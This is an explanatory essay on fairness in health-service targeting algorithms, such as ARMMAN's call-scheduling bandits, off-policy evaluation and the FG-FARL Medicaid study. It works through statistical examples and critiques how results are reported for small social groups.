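Managers may find it easier to point out a bad decision than to write a reward. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts with examples of good decisions and searches for rewards that would explain them. *IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health* applies this idea to ARMMAN's phone calls with a method called WHIRL.

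ARMMAN's program had received the same reward for every mother who listened, so it made many calls to mothers with risk scores of 0 or 1. ARMMAN considered these calls less valuable, because lower-risk mothers have other sources of help. A manager can correct this with an instruction such as "move calls from risk scores 0 and 1 to scores 2 and 3". WHIRL then works in four steps:

1. It takes ten weeks of real call records and reassigns calls at random from lower-risk to higher-risk mothers.
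2. It searches for a reward for each mother in each state that would make the Whittle index likely to produce the altered records.
3. It simulates the next ten weeks under the old and new rewards, and shows the manager who would get calls and who would listen.
4. The manager approves the new rewards or gives another instruction.

The researchers tested WHIRL on 2021 data from 2,127 mothers in Mumbai, with 71 calls a week. In simulation, the new rewards moved many calls to higher-risk mothers, who then listened more, while lower-risk mothers listened less. ARMMAN had not yet used the new rewards to decide whom to call.

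The researchers also tried a handwritten reward, which gave higher-risk mothers 1 for listening and 0 for not listening, and lower-risk mothers the same reward in both cases. This left 388 of the 597 higher-risk mothers with no chance of a call, compared with 7 under WHIRL. The handwritten reward still favoured the mothers whose listening was easiest to improve. WHIRL had learned from records in which calls were spread at random among higher-risk mothers. The designers introduced that even spread in their first step, as the manager's instruction did not mention it.

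A correction can change who gets calls without getting them to listen much more. In another simulation, mothers who did not own their phones got 54 per cent more calls but listened only 1 per cent more. When the instruction was to favour mothers likely to respond, that group got 260 per cent more calls and listened 11 per cent more. Seeing both results would help a manager decide how much listening to give up for a fairer distribution of calls.

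WHIRL reflects only the preferences of the manager who gives the instruction. The simulation in step 3 can reveal a mistake, but the same manager decides whether to go ahead, and the mothers have no say. The researchers expect managers in different Indian states to want different things, but WHIRL has no way to combine their instructions. Averaging the learned rewards would work poorly because their scale is arbitrary, so one manager's rewards could outweigh another's. It would be better for the managers to agree on an instruction, or to compare the simulated results and vote.

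Managers can also state their goals in words. *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks* (2024) describes a system in which a language model turns a request into a reward, although ambiguous requests can produce the wrong one. In *Balancing Act*, Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024) found that when a request named two groups, this system sometimes helped one group and harmed the other.

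In their version, the language model writes 20 candidate rewards. A separate program scores each candidate on every part of the request, then selects one with a welfare function the user has chosen. They tested it on data from ARMMAN's programme, with simulated responses to calls. The combined gain for the groups named in the requests was 13.1 per cent, compared with 6.8 per cent under the older system. Asking the new system to leave the distribution across other characteristics unchanged reduced unintended shifts by about two-thirds.

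Verma and colleagues compare the parts of a request to voters, but when a manager asks for priority for older mothers and mothers on low incomes, the mothers themselves haven't voted. If the manager forgets to mention a group, that group has no voter, and the welfare function can't correct the omission. The system usefully makes the manager's trade-offs easier to see, but it doesn't give anyone else a say in them.

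### What a legitimate choice requires

With any of these methods, some people may lose out and believe the result is wrong. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin argued that such people can still accept a health care decision as legitimate if it meets certain conditions. Decision-makers must publish their reasons, which must be ones that fair-minded people would consider relevant. There must also be a way to challenge and revise the decision, and someone must enforce these rules.

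A useful reason explains why the service chose this policy over its closest rivals. Calling the Thai recommendation a compromise between three objectives does not explain the choice, because many of the other 126 policies are compromises too. The service could say that it chose R over P and Q because members of B can expect ten fewer healthy years than members of A. Members of A can check that claim and argue about whether it justifies their loss. The service would also have to use the same reason in later decisions or explain why it no longer applies.

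Songserm and colleagues give some reasons of this kind, such as their estimate that cutting the nutrition budget from 4.2 to 3.0 billion baht would avert 67,000 fewer DALYs and raise the Gini index from 0.187 to 0.234. After 28 provincial officials saw explanations like this, their average trust in the system rose from 5.2 to 7.8 out of 10. However, a clear explanation can also increase trust in a wrong estimate, so people outside the service need access to the assumptions behind the estimate.

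Publishing the rejected options lets people check the reasons for the choice. Few people would read the details of 127 policies, but a health authority could publish the closest alternatives and what each group would gain under them. In Thailand, this would include the cost-optimal policy and its Gini index. The authority should also list the options that experts removed earlier and why. Officials may worry that this will encourage every group to campaign for its favourite policy. That is a real drawback, but without the published options, members of group A would not know that they could have gained 12 healthy years per 100 people instead of 3.

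Songserm and colleagues accept that affected communities still need ways to contest decisions. The people hearing an appeal need the power to order a new set of policies, because choosing again from the same set may not help a group that was missing from the objectives, as the seasonal workers in C were.

Individual mistakes need a faster process. A mother whose record wrongly shows that she owns her phone could miss months of calls while a committee considers the whole policy, so a health worker should be able to correct the record and add her to the next list. But people with little schooling or no phone of their own are probably the least likely to appeal, so a service cannot take a lack of complaints as evidence that its policy harms nobody.

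## Checking the effects on each group

Complaints are an unreliable guide to harm, so a health service needs to estimate a policy's effects on each group before adopting it and measure them afterwards. To make the estimate without trying the policy on patients, the service can either run the policy in a simulator or use records of past decisions to estimate how patients would have fared under it, which is called *off-policy evaluation*. Wang and colleagues used both methods on ARMMAN's data.

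A simulator can test a policy nobody has tried, but its forecasts depend on its transition probabilities. Off-policy evaluation relies on what happened to real patients, so it works only if staff sometimes took the actions the new policy would take.

### Reweighting old records

The basic method, *importance weighting*, gives more weight to patients whose recorded treatment is more likely under the new policy than under the old one. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) compares this to selecting the patients whose care happened to match the new policy.

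Suppose health workers picked 20 of 100 mothers who had stopped listening, at random, and called them. Eight of these 20 started listening again, as did 8 of the other 80. The service wants to know how many would have started again if each mother's chance of a call had been 0.6 instead of 0.2.

1. For each mother, divide the probability of her recorded action under the new policy by its probability under the old one. Mothers who got a call have a weight of 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, and the others have a weight of 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5.
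2. Add up the weights of the mothers who returned: 8 × 3 + 8 × 0.5 = 28.
3. Divide by the number of mothers: 28 / 100 = 0.28.

If a policy makes a decision every week, a mother's weight is the product of her weekly weights. With the same probabilities each week, a mother who got five calls in five weeks has a weight of 243, and one who got none has a weight of 0.03. A few unusual mothers can then determine the result. The *effective sample size* measures how serious this is:

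(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For the single week, this is 100² / 200 = 50, so the 100 records are equivalent to about 50. Each further week roughly halves that number, and after five weeks the records are equivalent to about 3.

The problem can be much worse in real records. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) evaluates learned policies for drug treatment after a stroke. In one test, the records of 44,894 patients had an effective sample size of 93.6. This is 0.21 per cent of the number of patients, while a common rule of thumb is at least 10 per cent. The largest weight was about 980 trillion.

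The *doubly robust* estimate reduces the problem by using the weights only to correct a model's mistakes. Suppose a model predicts that 35 per cent of mothers return after a call and 10 per cent without one. Its prediction for the new policy is 0.6 × 0.35 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.25. It predicted that 7 of the 20 called mothers would return, but 8 did. Its prediction for the others was correct. The one extra mother has a weight of 3, so the correction is 3 / 100 = 0.03 and the estimate is again 0.28. The estimate is called doubly robust because it is sound if either the model or the weights are right. But *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) points out that the estimate still depends on the effective sample size.

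Neither method can correct for unrecorded reasons behind staff decisions. If health workers had called the mothers who sounded keenest, calls would look more effective than they are. A large disagreement between methods is one warning sign. In the stroke study, the doubly robust estimate and a purely model-based one differed by 0.055, above the study's limit of 0.02. The difference fell to 0.007 after the researchers adjusted the reward for confounding. Agreement is weaker evidence that the estimates are sound, because the same missing information can bias both.

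### A group of 100 instead of 10,000

If a share p of n people return, a 95 per cent interval for the true share is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

For reweighted records, n is the effective sample size. The table uses the estimate of 28 per cent throughout.

| Evidence | Interval with 10,000 members | Interval with 100 members |
|---|---|---|
| A trial of the new policy | 27.1 to 28.9% | 19 to 37% |
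| One week of reweighted records | 26.8 to 29.2% | 16 to 40% |
| Five weeks of reweighted records | 23 to 33% | no useful limits |

The interval for a group of 100 people is ten times as wide as for a group of 10,000, because the width shrinks with the square root of the number of people. If the policy left a group 5 percentage points worse off than the rest, a trial with 10,000 members of that group would show the difference clearly, but a trial with 100 could easily miss it. A finding of "no significant difference" for a small group may therefore reflect only the group's size.

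### Care management for Medicaid patients

*Feasibility-Guided Fair Adaptive Offline Reinforcement Learning for Medicaid Population Health Management* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2025) uses records from Waymark, a US company whose care teams support Medicaid patients. Each week, the teams decide whom to contact, how, and when to follow up. The records contain nine types of action, from a text message to a home visit. The reward is negative when a patient has an adverse event and 0 otherwise, so a value closer to 0 means less harm. The paper groups patients by age, sex, race, neighbourhood deprivation, heavy use of services, mental health or substance use problems, and eligibility for a second public insurance programme.

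Their method, FG-FARL, first estimates the risk of an adverse event from the patient's current state. It then sets a risk threshold for each group and learns only from records below it, which it treats as safe. The planner chooses one of two targets:

- The *coverage* target sets the thresholds so that about 90 per cent of each group's records count as safe.
- The *harm* target sets each threshold as high as possible while keeping the rate of adverse events among the group's safe records under a shared cap.

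Groups with fewer than 200 records use the general threshold, so the smallest groups get no adjustment of their own.

The main comparison is with fair behaviour cloning. Behaviour cloning trains a program to copy what staff did, and the fair version gives more weight to groups with a smaller share of safe records. Despite its different name, FG-FARL also learns by copying staff.

With the coverage target, between 87.5 and 88.1 per cent of each racial group's records counted as safe, and the rate of adverse events among those records was 1.1 to 1.2 per cent. With the harm target, 99.6 to 99.7 per cent counted as safe, and the rate was 1.6 to 1.8 per cent. The harm target excluded almost no records because its cap was too loose, at about 3.1 per cent, which was 2 percentage points above the general threshold.

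The doubly robust estimate of overall value was −0.157 for FG-FARL, with an interval of [−0.171, −0.144], and −0.158 for fair behaviour cloning, with an interval of [−0.172, −0.143]. The data therefore did not separate the methods. The results by race were just as close:

| Group | Episodes of care | FG-FARL | Fair behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 99 | −0.156 [−0.224, −0.103] | −0.156 [−0.217, −0.096] |
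| Black | 430 | −0.123 [−0.153, −0.095] | −0.123 [−0.152, −0.096] |
| Hispanic | 111 | −0.199 [−0.273, −0.130] | −0.199 [−0.266, −0.138] |
| Other | 647 | −0.206 [−0.235, −0.180] | −0.206 [−0.232, −0.178] |
| White | 713 | −0.127 [−0.151, −0.107] | −0.127 [−0.147, −0.104] |

Under FG-FARL, the interval for Asian patients is 2.75 times as wide as the one for White patients, about what the square-root rule predicts. Making the interval for Asian patients as narrow as the overall interval would take roughly 2,000 episodes instead of 99.

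The table also shows a gap that neither method closed. Estimated harm was about 60 per cent higher for patients in the "Other" group than for White patients. The intervals for these two groups do not overlap, although Basu and colleagues write that the estimates overlap across groups.

Equal coverage doesn't mean equal care here. Whether a record counts as safe depends on the patient's risk, not on what staff did, so the method leaves out the riskiest tenth of each group's records, which may well include the patients who most need help. The learned policy also barely distinguishes between patients. Its largest published coefficient is 0.004, so a typical difference in age or time since enrolment changes the odds of an action by less than half a per cent. Policies that recommend nearly the same mix of actions to everyone will have nearly the same value.

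As a further check, they trained another policy with neural networks and estimated its value. The estimates ranged from −4.3 to 4.2 across runs. The check failed, because the reward is never positive and so the value can't be either. They treat it as a sensitivity test and rely on the simpler estimates, which is sensible, though those estimates could still be wrong even if they are stable.

Basu and colleagues conclude that FG-FARL improves fairness at comparable value. To support a claim of fairness without loss, a planner should decide in advance how large a loss would matter, say 0.005, and then show that the interval for the difference between the policies excludes any larger loss. Both policies were evaluated on the same episodes, so this interval could be much narrower than the two separate ones. The planner needs this interval for every group, because a small average loss can be a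 large loss for a few people. The ventilator study's claim that fairness did not compromise survival needs the same test.

### Cost and service use as measures of need

A policy can look fair because its outcome measure understates one group's need. In the best-known case, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2019 on an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's future costs as a stand-in for need. Black patients had lower costs than equally ill White patients, partly because they had less access to care, so they were sicker than White patients with the same risk score. Correcting this would have raised the proportion of Black patients among those chosen for extra care from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

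Later work showed that a better measure can explain much more of a gap between groups. In a 2021 study of knee pain in *Nature Medicine*, Emma Pierson, Obermeyer and colleagues found that the standard X-ray grade explained only 9 per cent of the racial gap in pain. An algorithm that used the same X-rays but was trained on patients' own reports of pain explained 43 per cent.

It is a warning sign if one group is in worse health than another at the same predicted need. To check for this, a service has to compare the groups on a health measure that doesn't depend on access to care, such as blood tests or symptoms from a survey of everyone enrolled. The Medicaid reward could have this problem if it records an adverse event only when a patient reaches a hospital. A group that has trouble reaching one would then appear to suffer less harm.

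### One average effect for different groups

In the earlier calling example, an even split of 100 calls brought back 25 mothers with their own phones and 15 who shared one. A model that applied the average effect of a call to both groups would predict 20 in each, so the split would look fair.

*People of color hit hardest by air pollution*, by Proville and Roy, describes research by their employer, the US campaign group Environmental Defense Fund, and an economist at Carnegie Mellon University. The research found that older Black Americans are about three times as likely as White Americans to die from the same exposure to fine particles. Using one average effect for everyone understated total deaths by 9 per cent. It also understated the benefits to Black people of a rule on toxic emissions from power stations by 60 per cent. A planner who compared policies using the average could reject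 the one that saves the most lives.

This failure makes forecasts consistently too high for one group and too low for another. The remedy is to estimate the effect for each group and rank the policies again. Estimates for small groups are unreliable, so a planner can use *partial pooling*, which moves each group's estimate towards the overall average, and further when the group has less data. Suppose 28 per cent of all mothers return but only 18 per cent of one group do, and true rates typically differ between groups by about 5 percentage points. Partial pooling would raise the group's estimate to about 22 per cent if it had 100 members, and would hardly change it if it had 10,000. The planner should publish the raw figure too, because pooling can hide a real difference in a small group.

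### Simulators that fit the majority

A simulator can match the overall listening rate almost exactly and still be badly wrong about a small group. If it overstates listening by 20 percentage points in a group that makes up 5 per cent of mothers, and is accurate for the rest, the overall error is only 1 point.

The effect of an action is often the least certain part. In *Restless Multi-Armed Bandits for Maternal and Child Health*, Verma, Mate and colleagues (2023) trained a model on five weeks of data from 19,944 mothers in ARMMAN's programme, but only 3 per cent of the recorded transitions followed a call. That is at most about 3,000 calls, or 60 for a group that makes up 2 per cent of mothers. For an earlier system, *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* grouped mothers with similar behaviour into 40 clusters. A few clusters had no usable data on calls, so the researchers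 filled in the missing probabilities with a rule of thumb.

Testing a policy on the estimates used to plan it can hide such errors. The simulator in *Context in Public Health for Underserved Communities* uses the same estimates of mothers' behaviour that ARMMAN uses for its decisions. If these estimates overstate how well a group responds to calls, a plan based on them will look good for that group in the simulator too.

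A model that is good for choosing whom to call may still forecast badly. Verma and colleagues compared a model trained to predict mothers' behaviour with one trained to produce good call lists, an approach they call *decision-focused learning*. The decision-focused model had a larger average error in the transition probabilities (0.31 against 0.25), but 41 per cent of the mothers it ranked highest belonged on the ideal list, compared with 22 per cent for the other model. A service could reasonably use the decision-focused model to choose whom to call, but it should use a different one to forecast the effects on each group.

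Before trusting a simulator, a planner can run the old policy in it and compare the results with what happened to each group, using records that were not used to build the simulator. The planner looks for a large error in one group despite a good overall match. Even a good match in every group supports the simulator's forecasts only for actions that staff took often.

### Behaviour that changes after launch

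People's responses may change once a policy is running. In ARMMAN's pilot tests, a first call brought back about 30 per cent of mothers who had stopped listening, but a repeat call three weeks later brought back only 20 per cent. A model that records only whether a mother is listening would predict the same effect both times. ARMMAN therefore spaced calls further apart and later allowed only one per mother.

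New participants may also differ from earlier ones. Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Listenership*, followed three cohorts of mothers who enrolled in October, November and December 2023. Calls were followed by better answers to some health questions in the first two cohorts combined, but made no significant difference in the third. Mothers in the third cohort already listened more, which the researchers think left less room for improvement.

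A gap between forecast and actual results that grows month by month in one group suggests that behaviour has changed. To find out whether the policy is still helping, the service needs a comparison group. It could assign a small share of its calls by lottery within each group and compare the mothers who win with those who lose. With 300 calls a week, 5 per cent would be 15 calls a week, or 780 a year. The lottery would also give the service known probabilities for importance weighting when it next evaluates a new policy.

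### What the field trials measured

ARMMAN's programmes have had more field testing than most systems of this kind, but the published trials contain little about differences between social groups.

| Year of calls | Mothers | Outcome | Results by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 23,003 | Weekly listening | None |
| 2022 | 9,000 | Weekly listening | By amount of listening only |
| 2024 | 34,453 | Listening, and a survey of 1,551 mothers | None by social group |
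| 2025 (Kilkari) | 12,906 | Share of calls answered | None by social group |

In the first week of the 2021 trial, the program called only mothers who had stopped listening, all of them from just 4 of the 40 clusters. Calls in order of enrolment reached 20 clusters. By week seven, 31.2 per cent of the lapsed mothers the program had called in the first week were listening again, compared with 13.7 per cent of those called in order of enrolment. However, the system assigned mothers to clusters using registration details such as income and education, so calling from so few clusters could leave some kinds of mothers without calls.

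ARMMAN and its research partners later compared the mothers on SAHELI's call lists with everyone enrolled. Mothers with little or no schooling made up 5.5 per cent of those called and 2.8 per cent of those enrolled. Mothers from households earning 5,000 to 10,000 rupees a month made up almost 40 per cent of those called and about 30 per cent of those enrolled. These figures are good evidence that the system did not neglect these mothers, but they do not show how much the calls helped them.

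The 2022 trial compared decision-focused learning, the older method and no calls, with 3,000 mothers in each group. Decision-focused learning reduced the decline in listening by 31 per cent (p = 0.024). The older method reduced it by only 10 per cent, down from 32 per cent a year earlier, and the 10 per cent could easily have been chance (p = 0.48). The difference between the older method's two results could also be chance, since the first was only just significant.

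Verma and colleagues report that the mothers who listened least benefited most. But they ranked mothers by how much they listened during the trial, so the lowest listeners in each group may have been different kinds of mothers. A separate comparison of 5,000 mothers avoided this problem by ranking them by how much they had listened before the calls. The quarter who had listened least gained 39 seconds of listening over three months, compared with an average gain of about 12 seconds.

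A breakdown by schooling would have been possible but not very informative. The calls produced about 0.19 extra weeks of listening per mother, and the p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.17. For a group that makes up 5 per cent of mothers, the margin would be about 0.74, four times the effect.

In the 2024 trial, mothers who received calls listened 3.6 per cent more afterwards, while listening fell by 8.5 per cent among comparable mothers without calls. A survey of 23 questions about health and the programme followed. Besides the improvement for calcium tablets described earlier, Dasgupta and colleagues highlight the result for the baby's birth weight (p = 0.008). They interpret this as better knowledge, but an answer counted as correct only if the baby weighed at least 2.5 kilograms, so a mother who knew that her baby weighed 2.2 kilograms got no credit. Nearly all mothers in both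 groups said they knew the weight.

With 23 questions, about one difference would reach the 5 per cent level by chance. A strict correction would require a p-value below about 0.002, and none of the results meets that threshold. The comparison may also favour the calls, because the researchers surveyed only mothers in the treatment group who had answered the health worker's call (3,469 of the 4,495 selected) and could not apply the same filter to the control group. Mothers who answer such calls may already take better care of their health. The trial provides some evidence of healthier behaviour, but not enough to tell whether poorer mothers gained as much as others. The 2026 review of the whole project by Verma and colleagues does not report outcomes by income or education either.

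The Kilkari trial tested a program that learns what time of day each woman tends to answer the phone. In *Learning to Call*, Dasgupta, Maniyar and colleagues (2025) report that women answered 46.3 per cent of calls under the program and 44.8 per cent under random timing. The program's group was already 0.5 percentage points ahead before the trial, so the gain was probably closer to 1 point than 1.5. The analysis also left out women who had dropped out of the service, and the researchers again had no demographic data.

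The Thai pilot reported gains by income. ARMMAN could do the same with its existing data by pooling its three trials and publishing the results by schooling, income and phone ownership, with an uncertainty interval for each group. In its next trial, it could recruit extra mothers from the smallest groups. If 3,000 mothers without schooling received calls and 3,000 did not, the estimate for them would be about as precise as the 2022 estimate for everyone.
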